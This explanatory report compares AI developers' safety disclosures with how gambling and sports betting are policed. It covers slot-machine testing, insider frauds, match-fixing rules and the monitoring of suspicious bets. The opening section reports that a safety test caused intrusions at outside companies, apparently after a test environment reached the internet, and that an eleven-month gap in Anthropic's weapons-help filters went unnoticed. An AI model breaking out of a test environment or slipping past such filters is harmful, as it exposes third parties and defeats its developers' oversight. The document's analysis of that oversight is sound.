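A developer's failure to publish safety results is the hardest fault for outsiders to find, because they have to know that something is missing. Occasionally they can tell from a public test score. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance, so The Midas Project asked whether it had published any. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied. It later said that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

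A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If so, Google may have done all the tests it promised, but users went a week without seeing the results.

Outsiders had even less information about the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. In OpenAI's case, both OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face could have reported a break-in regardless of what OpenAI said, but it might not have been able to explain that a safety test had caused it. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of the incident.

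According to Freedman and Hadfield, Anthropic's break-ins began after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The company searched its records only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to. The three affected companies might have found traces in their own systems, but the public had no way of knowing about the break-ins, and for those months Anthropic didn't know either. Any safety report it published during that time would have omitted them without anybody deciding to hide them.

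In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anthropic then revised its past risk rating for known kinds of weapons upward. An outside auditor who had checked only the arithmetic in Anthropic's earlier reports would have missed the gap too.

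Disclosures like these embarrass the company and count against the idea that developers publish only what helps them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information Anthropic volunteered, assuming the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

Testing that assumption would require comparing developers' disclosures with a list of incidents that others had detected independently. That list would include the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI did disclose, though it could hardly have expected to keep it secret. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour because nobody outside the company appears to have known about the break-ins.

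## How is gambling policed when the operator produces the result itself?

A casino, like an AI developer, knows far more about its own results than anyone outside it. A player who loses 50 spins in a row can't tell a faulty slot machine from bad luck. Gambling regulators therefore examine a machine before the public plays it, limit who can touch it afterwards, and compare what it pays with what it should pay. Nevada's current rules cover all three steps.

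### From a published standard to an approved version

In Nevada, the Gaming Control Board investigates and inspects, while the Gaming Commission sets the rules and can make the final decision. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), every bet on a slot machine must have a theoretical return of at least 75% of the money staked. A machine also may not change its behaviour based on how much it has actually paid out. Without that ban, a machine could pay out less after a week of high payouts, and its average would look right even though later players faced worse odds.

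The board's chair publishes more detailed technical standards. Casinos and manufacturers can propose changes or object to them, but the chair and the commission decide.

The manufacturer of a new machine hires a private test laboratory registered with the board. The laboratory must use test methods the board has approved in advance, and its own employees must do the testing unless the chair agrees otherwise. Its report lists the problems it found, how they were resolved, and any modification the manufacturer failed to mention. The laboratory also confirms that the source code it read produces the same software that runs in the machine, because a manufacturer could otherwise submit compliant code and sell machines that run different software.

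The report includes a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so an inspector can later check whether a casino machine still runs the approved version.

The board can then take two working machines and dismantle them. Its laboratory writes a report explaining how the machine works, but the report must not take a position on whether to approve the machine. The manufacturer confirms the report's explanation under penalty of perjury, and the chair either decides or refers the case to a higher authority. The chair can also order a casino trial of up to 180 days, during which the manufacturer may not alter the machine without permission.

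Approval applies to a particular version, so any change to software that affects whether a bet wins or loses needs the chair's approval first. New artwork usually doesn't. In an emergency, the chair can orally approve a change meant to stop cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to file the paperwork. If a manufacturer learns that an approved machine no longer meets the standards, it has three business days to tell the board. The chair can withdraw approval, and the withdrawal stays in force while the manufacturer appeals.

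Britain gives online operators more discretion over changes. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) requires an outside test for a "major" update, one that may affect a game's fairness, but lets operators release "minor" updates after their own tests. For example, a new sound format is minor, but rewriting the code that arranges a game's symbols so that it runs faster is major, even if the rules stay the same. The operator classifies each update together with its test laboratory, and an approved laboratory audits those decisions every year. The audit report to the regulator must include faults even if the operator corrects them during the audit.

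### How many plays does it take to find a fault?

Once a machine is in a Nevada casino, the casino does most of the routine checking. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Minimum Internal Control Standards* (2023) for slot machines require someone from outside the department that runs the machines to check, at least once a year, that a sample of game programs are unaltered approved versions. A state law, reproduced in Justia's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022), also allows the board to inspect any machine offered for play.

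Every month, the casino also compares each machine's actual "hold", the share of stakes it keeps, with the share it should keep in theory. Managers from inside and outside the slot department review the figures. They must investigate large gaps within 30 days, but the standard doesn't define "large".

For the British online game described earlier, with its standard deviation of 5.6, such a comparison needs more than 300,000 plays to reliably detect a two-point fall in the true return. Suppose a fault lowers that return from 91.68% to 89.68%. After 300,000 plays, the Gambling Commission allows the measured return to differ from 91.68% by about two points. The measured return will scatter around 89.68%, so about half the time it will land inside the allowed range and the operator will miss the fault.

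To catch it 80% of the time, the operator needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 5.6 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 615,000 plays.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 limits the chance of missing the fault to 20%, and 0.02 is the two-point shortfall. The calculation assumes players stake the same amount each time.

| Plays measured | Allowed gap (points) | Chance of catching a two-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 20% |
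| 300,000 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 615,000 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 825,000 | 1.21 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 95% |

A popular online game with 100,000 plays a day would reach 615,000 in about six days. A single casino machine, at 6,000 plays a day, would need more than three months. At £1 a play, players would lose an extra £12,300 over those 615,000 plays. A one-point shortfall would take four times as many plays to find.

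Combining figures from different versions of a game can hide a fault in one of them. If a fifth of the plays are on phones and only the phone version pays out two points too little, the overall return falls by 0.4 points. The operator would need about 15 million plays to notice the fault in the combined figures. If it measured the phone version separately, it would need 615,000 phone plays, or about 3 million plays in all. The Gambling Commission tells operators not to combine figures so broadly that they miss such errors.

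False alarms are a problem too. A casino that tested 2,000 fair machines at 95% confidence would expect about 100 of them to fail. The British regulator therefore treats one failure as a reason to look further rather than as proof of a fault.

Payout monitoring is much worse at detecting theft. If someone fraudulently wins £10,000 during a period in which customers make a million £1 plays, the payout rises by one percentage point, which is within the 1.10 points allowed. To stop this kind of fraud, casinos rely mainly on controlling who has access to the machines and the money.

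### Who may open a machine or count the money

Nevada's standards divide the work so that one dishonest employee can't both take money and hide the loss.

| Task | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Removing cash boxes from machines | At least three employees, one of them from outside the slot department |
| Obtaining the keys to the boxes' contents | Employees from three separate departments |
| Counting coins | At least three employees, on a team independent of both the slot department and the department that receives the money |
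| Opening the program board of certain high-jackpot machines | Somebody from outside the slot department |
| Auditing slot operations | Somebody independent of those operations |

The people counting the coins are not allowed to see the machines' records of the money taken in until they have finished counting and handed over the money. Otherwise, they might pocket any surplus and report a total that matched the records. In casinos with networked meters, accounting staff compare the count with the meter records. They have seven days to investigate any difference above 1% or $100, whichever is greater.

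Surveillance staff mostly act as witnesses. When an employee checks out the keys to the coin cabinets, surveillance staff can watch that employee instead of two colleagues going along. But three people from separate departments must physically take part in using the emergency key to the electronic key cabinet, and someone watching on camera doesn't count.

Requiring three people helps most when they are unlikely to conspire. If one employee in 50 would steal given the chance, three employees picked at random would all be willing only one time in 125,000. But colleagues who work together every night can recruit one another, so the real risk is higher.

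Outside accountants check larger casinos against the same standards. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *CPA MICS Compliance Checklist* (2023) has separate marks for procedures the accountant verified by observation or examination and those verified only "per representation", meaning based on what the casino said. Readers of the completed checklist can therefore see how much of the audit relies on the casino's own statements.

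### Ron Harris, the inspector

These controls assume that the inspectors are honest. Ron Harris worked in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's games laboratory. The State of New Jersey's *Reid E. McNeal*, an official entry on Harris's accomplice, describes Harris as an engineer who specialised in detecting software and devices made for cheating slot machines.

Harris tampered with the tools that the board's agents used to check machines, so an honest agent could corrupt a machine by inspecting it. By late 1994, Harris had also found a way to predict the results of some electronic games. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that Harris and McNeal won $10,000 in less than five minutes from a Las Vegas machine that ran keno, a lottery-like game in which players pick numbers. They then won a $100,000 keno prize in Atlantic City, New Jersey. Authorities arrested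 McNeal at the casino before it paid the prize, and arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas.

The arrest took place on January 15, 1995, and the board fired Harris a couple of days later, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology*. In August 1996, he pleaded guilty to four counts of slot cheating. The Sun's *Ex-Control Board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999) credits Rex Carlson, who managed the laboratory where Harris worked, with uncovering the cheating on Nevada's slot machines.

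The scheme went undetected after the smaller win in Las Vegas and was exposed only by a very large win in a state where Harris had no official role. If Harris had kept to modest prizes in Nevada, the fraud might have lasted much longer.

Current Nevada rules are hard to tie to the case. Laboratory staff must now review one another's work, which would make it harder for a single tester to cheat unnoticed. But that rule dates from 2012 and covers private laboratories, not the board's own staff.

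### Eddie Tipton and the lottery draw

Lotteries that draw numbers by computer use many of the same safeguards as casinos. In Britain, a lottery that takes more than £250,000 a year in remote entries, such as those made online, must have an approved test laboratory examine its random number generator. It also needs an outside security audit every year. Smaller lotteries can show the regulator in other ways that they meet the standards.

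The Multi-State Lottery Association in the United States kept its drawing computer in a glass room, disconnected from the internet. Cameras watched it around the clock, and two people had to be present for anyone to use it, according to ITPro's *US lottery security head 'fixed results'*. Eddie Tipton was the association's security director. According to a news report quoted by Gelman (2016), the association served 37 states and territories, and Tipton also managed the random number generators for some national games. He was therefore responsible both for equipment that produced winning numbers and for the security meant to protect it.

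Prosecutors said Tipton bought a ticket worth $14.3 million in December 2010, although Iowa law barred him from playing. Nobody received the prize. The case was due for trial more than four years after the purchase and ended in a conviction. Investigators then linked him to winning tickets in Kansas, and prosecutors brought charges over jackpots worth $8 million in Colorado, Wisconsin and Oklahoma.

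*Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016) cites a report that the number generator had apparently been made to produce predictable numbers on three days of the year, after it had passed a security audit. If someone changed the software after the audit, comparing its fingerprint with that of the audited version before each draw should have revealed the change, as long as someone other than Tipton did the check. If the code that rigged the draws was already there but inactive, only a careful reading of the program would have found it. Statistical tests of the winning numbers would have been unlikely to detect the rigging, because the draws were normal on every other day.

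Lottery officials said afterwards that they had made changes to keep their games secure and fair, according to Iowa State University's *Hot Lotto scandal prompts security changes*. We Are Iowa's *Iowa Lottery reviews security after Eddie Tipton $14 million fraud case* reported that the Iowa Lottery also reviewed its security. Both announcements came from organisations that needed to regain players' trust.

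Tipton's lawyer, Dean Stowers, pointed out that if the draws were rigged, the lotteries had been selling tickets for games that weren't legitimate and might owe the players something. Stowers was defending a client, but his point is sound. A lottery that finds fraud in its own draws may have to compensate players, which gives it a reason not to look very hard.

### Who pays the laboratory?

A test laboratory has its own financial stake, because its income depends on manufacturers and operators choosing it. Under Nevada's regulation, the laboratory and its client settle the fee entirely between themselves, and the laboratory gives its results to the client, which submits them to the board. In Britain, the operator picks a laboratory from an approved list and agrees the scope of the testing with it, though the scope must be enough to assess compliance.

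Nevada used to do more of this work itself. When it brought in private laboratories, Mark Lipparelli, then the board's chairman, said 10% to 15% of the equipment brought to the state's laboratory had been failing, according to CasinoVendors' *Gaming labs ready as Net poker nears*. Under the new system, the board would in theory see only products that had already passed. That saves the state time, but the board sees fewer failures. A press article on the website of BMM, one of the laboratories, reported that some of the board's staff would audit the laboratories and "watch the watchdog".

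The arrangement resembles that of the Gujarat factories that hired their own pollution auditors. Nevada has stronger protections on paper:

- A laboratory, its staff and its owners may not hold a financial interest in any gambling manufacturer or operator, or help to design a product.
- A new employee who recently worked for a manufacturer may not test products from that job for a year.
- The laboratory signs its certification under penalty of perjury and must report any client that tries to influence it improperly.
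- The board can enter the laboratory's premises at any time.

These rules don't stop a laboratory from worrying that a strict reputation will drive clients away. Nevada can revoke a laboratory's registration, but, as in Gujarat, such a threat is weak if nobody checks the work, so much depends on how often the board repeats a laboratory's tests. The regulation requires on-site reviews "periodically" and doesn't specify how many tests must be repeated. Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*, a law firm's summary, reports that the board will rely on laboratories' certifications "to the fullest extent possible". Massachusetts certifies laboratories for a year at a time, but renewal is automatic once they pay a $2,000 fee, according to Justia (2024).

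Nevada first disciplined a private laboratory in 2018. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) had approved a cash wagering system for casinos without doing the required testing. The Nevada Appeal's *Nevada imposes $150,000 fine on New Jersey company* reports that GLI admitted the violations and was fined $150,000. *Nevada Gaming Commission Fines New Jersey-Based Company $150,000* (Roedel, 2018) gives the same figure, but KNPR's *Gaming Testing Company Agrees To Settlement In Control Board Case* (2018) puts the payment at $125,000.

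The case shows that the board could catch a laboratory that certified something it hadn't tested. But a skipped test is fairly easy to prove, because the laboratory has no records of it. It would be much harder to challenge a test that the laboratory did run but interpreted leniently for a good client.

The board also has a much harsher penalty. If the commission finds a laboratory unsuitable, every licensed manufacturer and operator must stop using it, and the products it certified can lose their approval if the same problem affects them. This penalty would be hard to use against a laboratory that much of the industry depends on, and KNPR described GLI as one of two companies doing this kind of testing. GLI is still in business, and the British Gambling Commission (2026) had several of its companies on its list of approved test laboratories in March 2026.

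### Do the rules reduce cheating?

There is little direct evidence that these controls work. The failure rate at Nevada's own laboratory suggests that testing kept some substandard equipment away from players, but many of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to cheat. The Harris and Tipton cases show that insiders could get around the controls, but not how many people the controls deterred or how many others cheated undetected. Nevada had disciplined no private laboratory before 2018, which could mean that the laboratories were careful or that the board rarely checked them.

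A convincing test would compare similar machines under different rules, but a state normally applies its rules to every casino at once. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence that changing how checkers are assigned, paid and rechecked can make them more truthful, though it concerned pollution, not gambling. Nevada could try something similar by assigning laboratories at random for some new products and retesting a sample of those products itself. Its board can already take machines apart and charge the manufacturer.

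## How do sports-betting rules keep control of an event apart from betting on it?

Unlike a casino, a bookmaker normally can't influence the result, and sports-betting rules try to keep it that way. They also try to stop players, referees and organisers, who can influence the result, from profiting through bets.

The main international treaty on the subject is the Council of Europe's Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions, usually called the Macolin Convention after the Swiss village where the first countries signed it in September 2014. The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental body separate from the European Union.

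### Four conflicts that countries must restrict

The British government reprinted the final text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions* (2026). Article 10 requires each country that joins to prevent conflicts of interest among the people and companies that provide sports betting. It names four things to restrict:

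- Clause (a) concerns providers betting on their own products. An employee who sets odds could otherwise offer 10 to 1 on something that has an even chance of happening, and then bet on it.
- Clause (b) concerns anyone who abuses a position as sponsor or part-owner of a sports organisation, either to help fix a competition or to misuse inside information. A betting company may sponsor a club, but it may not use its contacts there to learn the line-up early and adjust its odds.
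- Clause (c) concerns participants helping to set the odds for their own competition. A coach who advised a bookmaker could reveal secrets or deliberately mislead it.
- Clause (d) concerns control. If a betting company controls a competition's organiser or a participant, or one of them controls the betting company, the company should not offer bets on that competition.

The treaty calls for "restrictions", so a country can impose a complete ban or something milder. Clause (d) also does not restrict ownership itself, so a bookmaker that buys a league can keep it and take bets on other leagues.

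The treaty's definitions don't include "control". A bookmaker presumably controls a league if it owns 51% of the shares but not if it owns 5%, and each country has to decide the cases in between. A part-owner without control is subject only to clause (b), which lets it keep its shares and offer bets on the league as long as it doesn't abuse its position.

### Participants' bets and late referees

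Article 7 requires countries to encourage sports organisations to ban "competition stakeholders" from betting on competitions in which they are involved. The treaty uses this term for athletes, coaches, agents, medical staff, referees, and the owners and shareholders of the bodies that organise competitions.

Countries must also encourage sports to appoint referees and judges "at the latest possible stage". This leaves a criminal less time to find and bribe the right person. Suppose a league has 20 referees and a criminal can afford to bribe two of them. If the league names the referee three weeks before the match, the criminal can simply bribe that one. If it picks a referee at random on the morning of the match, the criminal has to bribe two in advance, with a one in ten chance that the league picks one of them. Late appointment does little in a small sport where the same two referees handle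 every match.

Article 7 is weaker than Article 10 because it requires countries only to "encourage" these rules, while Article 10 requires them to "adopt" measures on betting companies. The treaty leaves sports to discipline their own members, a principle it calls the autonomy of sport. Countries still have some leverage, since Article 8 requires them to withhold support, where appropriate, from sports organisations that don't apply their rules against match-fixing effectively.

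### Which countries are bound?

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions* lists 16 countries where the treaty is in force: Armenia, Belgium, France, Greece, Iceland, Italy, Lithuania, Moldova, Norway, Portugal, San Marino, Serbia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine. It took effect for Armenia on September 1, 2026. There may be one more country, because a British official put the number of ratifications at 17 on July 21 in the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

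Many more countries have signed the treaty without ratifying it, so its rules don't bind them. Brazil signed in late October, as Mazza (2026) reported in *Brazil signs Macolin Convention to strengthen fight against match-fixing*. Andorra and Monaco signed on November 3, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The United States has not signed.

Britain signed the Macolin Convention in 2018 but hadn't ratified it by June 2026, when the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Council of Europe Convention* (2026) announced that it intended to. A Lords committee backed the plan in September, according to *UK Lords Committee supports ratification of Macolin Convention* (Mamudi, 2026). The government considers existing British law sufficient and expects ratification to place no new requirements on sports or betting companies. Whether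 a country is bound by the convention is therefore a poor guide to whether its rules are strict.

### What betting companies ask of themselves

The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA) is a trade body run by and for licensed betting companies. Its *Members Code of Conduct* has a section on conflicts of interest that partly overlaps with the treaty.

| Conflict | Macolin Convention | IBIA code's section on conflicts |
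|---|---|---|
| Betting staff bet on their own company's products | Countries must restrict it | Members must restrict or prevent it |
| Sponsor or part-owner abuses its position | Countries must restrict it | Members should have no role in decisions that could harm an event's integrity |
| Participant helps set the odds | Countries must restrict it | No specific rule |
| Company offers bets on a competition it controls, or whose organiser controls it | Countries must restrict it | No specific rule |
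| Participant bets on their own competition | Countries must encourage sports to ban it | Members support such bans and report violations |

The code is strictest about employees. For instance, it bars them from betting on the basis of another member's alert about a suspicious match. It has no specific rule about members owning leagues or teams, and such a rule would affect the companies' own investments. The heaviest penalties it lists are suspension and loss of membership. The association's board decides when to impose them, and the board is drawn from an organisation that the association's members run.

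The Gambling Commission's *Misuse of inside information* (2025) goes further, telling British operators not to exploit inside information for the company's benefit. When a horse drops out of a race, bookmakers reduce the winnings on the remaining horses, and the reduction is larger if the missing horse had short odds. A bookmaker that secretly knew a horse wouldn't run could shorten that horse's odds just before it dropped out and pay every winner less. A ban on staff betting would not prevent this, because no staff member needs to place a bet.

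### What counts as inside information?

The Macolin Convention defines inside information as information about a competition that a person has because of their position in relation to the sport or the competition. The definition excludes information that is already published, commonly known, easily accessible to interested members of the public, or disclosed under the competition's rules.

The Gambling Commission's definition of inside information is similar at its core. A person must know the information because of their role in connection with an event, and it must not be public. It must also concern one of four subjects: who will take part, how they perform or are likely to perform, what will happen during play, or a non-sporting event that people can bet on. A television employee who knows the winner of a talent show therefore has inside information too. The Commission uses this definition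 when a sport's or employer's own rules lack an adequate one.

Expertise doesn't count as inside information. A bettor may know much more than others from watching horses train in a public area or paying for statistics that anyone can buy.

### The physiotherapist's friend

Suppose a football club's physiotherapist learns on Thursday that the team's striker can't play on Saturday. The physiotherapist tells a friend, who bets £500 that the team won't win. The bookmaker still thinks the team has a 60% chance of winning so, ignoring its profit margin, it offers £1,250, including the stake, if the team fails to win. Without the striker, the chance that the team fails to win is 55%. The bet's expected payout is therefore 0.55 × £1,250, or £687.50, which gives the friend an expected profit of £187.50.

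The injury is inside information because the physiotherapist knows about it through work, it isn't public, and it affects who will play. It is less clear whether the physiotherapist has misused it. The Gambling Commission defines misuse as use that is substantially unfair or amounts to cheating or fraud, including passing the information on "for betting purposes". A physiotherapist who wanted the friend to bet has misused it, but one who was only complaining about a bad day at work may not have. A sport that followed Article 7 literally would punish both, because the article covers "misuse or dissemination". It could also punish a physiotherapist who told a spouse the reason for working late.

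Whether the friend's bet was acceptable depends on what the friend knew. A Gambling Commission guide sorts cases into six levels, from legitimate expertise to match-fixing. Betting on restricted information obtained through a close association with an insider is at the fourth level, rated "severe". But if the physiotherapist said only that the team looked beatable, the friend might have had no reason to think this was restricted information, and the guide would then treat the bet as acceptable.

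One of the guide's examples is hard to defend. It sees no concern when someone works in a hospital that is treating a player for an undisclosed injury, on the grounds that the person could not reasonably have known the information was restricted. But hospital staff know that patients' injuries are confidential, and a hospital physiotherapist who used that knowledge to bet would have the same advantage as one employed by the club.

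Cancelling the friend's bet is also difficult. Under the Gambling Commission's *Betting integrity* code, operators should void a bet if the customer has broken the betting or inside-information rules of their sport, employer or professional body. This covers a physiotherapist who bets, but a friend with no connection to football may have broken no such rule. The regulator can itself consider voiding the bet, but it first has to learn about the conversation. The code is only good practice, so an operator can't be fined just for ignoring it.

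This gap matters because insiders often use other people to bet. Nigel Mawer, co-chair of Britain's Sports Betting Integrity Forum, told the Lords' International Agreements Committee on July 14 that fixing in lower-level sport often involves bets by a player's friends, family or business associates (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The T.M.C. Asser Instituut's *Study on risk assessment and management and prevention of conflicts of interest* (2014), a survey of EU countries, found that sports rarely seemed to enforce their rules on inside information. It recommended a clearer definition of the "third party" who receives it.

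The club could solve most of the problem by announcing the injury. The bookmaker would then cut the payout on the friend's bet to about £909, and the expected profit would disappear. The Gambling Commission encourages sports to release such news quickly for this reason, although a player may want to keep an injury private.

The physiotherapist may also have some control over the result. If the physiotherapist rules the striker out when he is fit, to help the friend's bet, the case becomes manipulation, which is at the top of the guide's scale.

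### Shares that fall outside the rules

The rules are weakest when a league or team owner has a minority share in a betting company. Suppose a person owns a football team and 5% of a bookmaker. The bookmaker doesn't control the team, and the owner doesn't control the bookmaker, so clause (d) doesn't apply. The ban on betting by participants doesn't clearly apply either, because the treaty defines betting as staking money on a future event, and buying shares in a bookmaker isn't a bet on any particular match.

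The owner can still profit from a defeat. If the bookmaker would lose £2 million on a win for the team, the owner's share of that loss would be £100,000. This is trivial compared with the value of winning a championship, but it could matter in a late-season match with nothing else at stake.

A company that sells live scores and statistics to bookmakers takes no bets, so it may not count as a "sports betting operator" under clause (d), even if a league owns all of it. The league would still earn more whenever bookmakers offered bets on more of its matches. Disclosure rules might not reveal this arrangement, because the treaty requires transparency about a sports organisation's funding only if the country supports that organisation financially, and a wealthy league may need no public money.

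### Does betting money help or weaken enforcement?

Supporters of sharing betting revenue with sports can point out that investigations are expensive. Mawer told the Lords that criminal prosecutions for match-fixing are very rare in Britain, so most of the work falls to sports bodies, and many small sports can't afford it. The Asser study recommended that sports and the gambling industry, rather than taxpayers, pay for integrity work.

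Karen Moorhouse, who runs the International Tennis Integrity Agency, told the same hearing that the agency's interests are "aligned with the betting industry", because betting companies also lose money to corruption. The four Grand Slam tournaments, the two main tours and the sport's world governing body fund the agency. It covers about 15,000 players and more than 100,000 matches a year, and 47 people received sanctions under tennis's anti-corruption rules in 2025. A body funded by the sport can evidently bring cases against the sport's players and officials.

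However, the interests are only partly aligned. A bookmaker loses when a fixer wins a bet, but it gains from offering more bets, and some of those make fixing easier. According to Mawer, betting companies looking for business during the Covid pandemic began offering many more kinds of bet on lower-level events, and they still do. Poorly paid players can now fix part of a match, such as one game in a set, and still win the match and its prize money.

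A sport that shares the revenue has a similar incentive. Suppose it earns £1,000 in betting revenue from each of 10,000 minor matches a year and spends £3 million of that £10 million on integrity work. If its investigators recommend ending betting on the riskiest fifth of matches, doing so would cost the sport £2 million a year, so it has a reason to prefer adding investigations to cutting bets. We can't tell from the 47 tennis sanctions whether this happens, because nobody knows how many cases a differently funded agency would have brought or which bets it would have opposed.

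### Forbid the holding, forbid the act, or require disclosure

Rules against conflicts of interest can forbid a person to hold a stake, forbid them to misuse it, or require them to disclose it. Regulators tend to forbid the stake when its holder can influence the result and can easily do without it. A footballer loses little by never betting on football, whereas an AI developer can't stop profiting from its own models. Bans on holding a stake are also easier to enforce than bans on misusing one. Investigators can find a bet in a player's betting account, but they can rarely tell from a missed penalty whether the player meant to miss. The Asser study favoured broad bans partly because "never bet on football" is easy to teach.

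British horse racing has a narrower ban for owners. Jockeys may not bet on the sport at all, but owners may bet on their own horses to win. They may not "lay" their horses, which means taking other people's bets and profiting if the horse loses. The regulator allows bets to win because they give owners another reason to want their horses to run well.

When a position of influence or inside knowledge is useful or unavoidable, regulators forbid misusing it rather than holding it. For example, clubs want sponsors, and physiotherapists have to know about injuries. To enforce these rules, authorities have to prove what someone did with their position, and often why, which is much harder than finding a bet in an account.

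Disclosure works best when the advantage comes from secrecy, as with the striker's injury. It does less about a league's shares in a bookmaker. Fans who know about the shares can be more sceptical of the league's decisions, but the league still earns money from every extra bet.

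## How are suspicious bets detected, investigated and judged?

A ban on betting by players and officials works only if someone notices violations. Bookmakers are usually the first to see the evidence, because they hold the customers' accounts and set the odds. They look for irregular betting, meaning bets that depart from the expected pattern in that market. Most of it has an innocent cause. Irregular betting becomes suspicious when reliable evidence links it to manipulation of the event.

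### One alert, step by step

Suppose a bookmaker normally takes about £300 on the second set of a minor tennis match. Then, within ten minutes, six accounts each stake £400 on the favourite to lose that set, and two of the accounts use the same phone. *MGA Review* (Walsh, 2026), an article on an inquiry by Malta's gambling regulator, lists similar warning signs, including clusters of bets on one market and accounts that share personal or technical details.

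The bookmaker's staff first look for an explanation. If they can't find one, and the company belongs to the International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), they raise an alert on its shared platform. IBIA's code of conduct requires every other member to reply quickly and in detail, stating whether it saw similar betting. IBIA tracks the speed and quality of the replies and shares the results with members every quarter, so competitors find out if a company ignores alerts.

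The replies help to identify pricing mistakes. A bookmaker that offers 4 to 1 on something with an even chance will attract a rush of shrewd customers, but rivals with more accurate odds won't. A pattern reported by several bookmakers is less informative, because fixers may spread their bets across companies to avoid attention, but news of an injury also sends customers to every bookmaker at once.

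The association's Betting Integrity Officer reviews the case and can ask members about the stakes and accounts involved. Members can send commercially sensitive details directly to the association so competitors don't see them. The officer checks whether public information or a pricing mistake could explain the bets, and confirms them as suspicious only after ruling out innocent causes.

The association then reports the case to the sport's governing body, a gambling regulator or another authority. It also requires the members that took the bets to report them, and it tells all members why it considered the alert suspicious. It takes no further action because it "is not an investigatory body".

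About 40% of cases now start with the association's partners outside the betting industry, according to IBIA's *67 Suspicious Alerts Reported in Q3 2026* (2026). For instance, a sport's governing body might hear a rumour about a match and ask bookmakers to search their records for bets on it.

### Monitoring prices across the market

Large bets also change the odds, which anyone can see. If a bookmaker pays £2.50 for every £1 staked on a team, including the stake, the odds imply that the team has a 40% chance of winning, ignoring the bookmaker's profit margin. If the payout falls to £1.67, the implied chance rises to 60%. A jump that large with no news about either team is a reason to investigate.

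Sportradar, a sports data company, monitors odds at more than 600 bookmakers and account data from hundreds of betting companies. According to Sportradar's *Integrity in Action* (2026), the company's software flags unusual patterns and human analysts review every alert.

Price monitoring can cover bookmakers that belong to no association, but it can miss small bets in obscure markets. In one football match, Sportradar found suspicious betting on corner kicks even though the main odds had stayed stable. Only the account data revealed that customers who rarely bet on corners had suddenly staked similar, unusually large amounts within short periods.

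Sportradar used AI to identify 682 of its 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, compared with 436 of 1,128 the year before. This increase doesn't show that precision improved, although the company takes it as a sign that it did. Precision is the share of flagged matches that were actually fixed, which the count doesn't measure.

### National platforms

The Macolin Convention also provides for national platforms, which connect a country's police, regulators, sports bodies and betting companies. The Council of Europe's *Alert and Surveillance System* describes a handbook that gives these platforms four alert levels, from green to red, with suggested procedures. The handbook also covers manipulation unrelated to betting, such as a team losing on purpose to get an easier opponent in the next round, which a betting monitor might never notice.

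Britain already has such a platform. The Sports Betting Integrity Panel (2010) proposed the unit at its centre, now called the Sports Betting Intelligence Unit, and recommended placing it within the Gambling Commission because of the regulator's legal powers. British betting companies' licences require them to send the regulator information about suspicious or irregular betting. Sports, police forces and members of the public can also report it.

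According to the Gambling Commission (2020), the unit logs the information in each report and looks for signs of a crime. If it finds any, it can call a meeting where the regulator, the police and the sport's governing body agree who will investigate and make sure that a disciplinary case doesn't damage a criminal one.

Watching a match rarely proves that it was fixed, so prosecutors usually have to show who knew whom and how the money moved. Sports governing bodies handle most cases and can act on weaker evidence. If the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a player is innocent, a criminal court should acquit, but a governing body that requires only that guilt be more likely than not can ban the player.

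The regulator can use its special investigative powers only for potential crimes, so it can't use them to help a sport with a purely disciplinary case. In a submission covered by Racing Post's *Gambling Commission accused of lacking 'resources, expertise and appetite'*, British sports bodies argued that other law enforcement agencies lacked the expertise to investigate corruption in sport, and that sports had no authority over outside criminals. They wanted the Gambling Commission to have stronger powers and a larger unit, with betting companies paying for it. The sports would benefit if someone else did this work, but they are right that a governing body can't discipline a criminal outside the sport.

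### What the published counts measure

The three organisations publish very different totals. The figures in the table come from IBIA's *Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025*, Sportradar's announcement *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026), and the Gambling Commission's *Sports betting integrity reports and engagement*.

| Organisation | Period | Count | Events monitored | Rate |
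|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBIA | 2025 | 300 suspicious alerts | More than 1.5 million | Below 1 in 5,000 |
| Sportradar | 2025 | 1,116 suspicious matches | More than 1 million | Below 1 in 896 |
| Gambling Commission | Year to March 2026 | 587 unusual or suspicious betting reports | No figure | – |

Sportradar's full report gives a rate of one in 709, which implies a total of about 791,000 matches rather than a million. The company says it doesn't monitor every competition in the same way, which may explain the difference.

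IBIA and Sportradar also disagree about which sports have the most suspicious betting.

| Sport | IBIA alerts, 2025 | Sportradar suspicious matches, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 110 | 618 |
| Tennis | 74 | 78 |
| Table tennis | 34 | 65 |
| Basketball | 27 | 233 |
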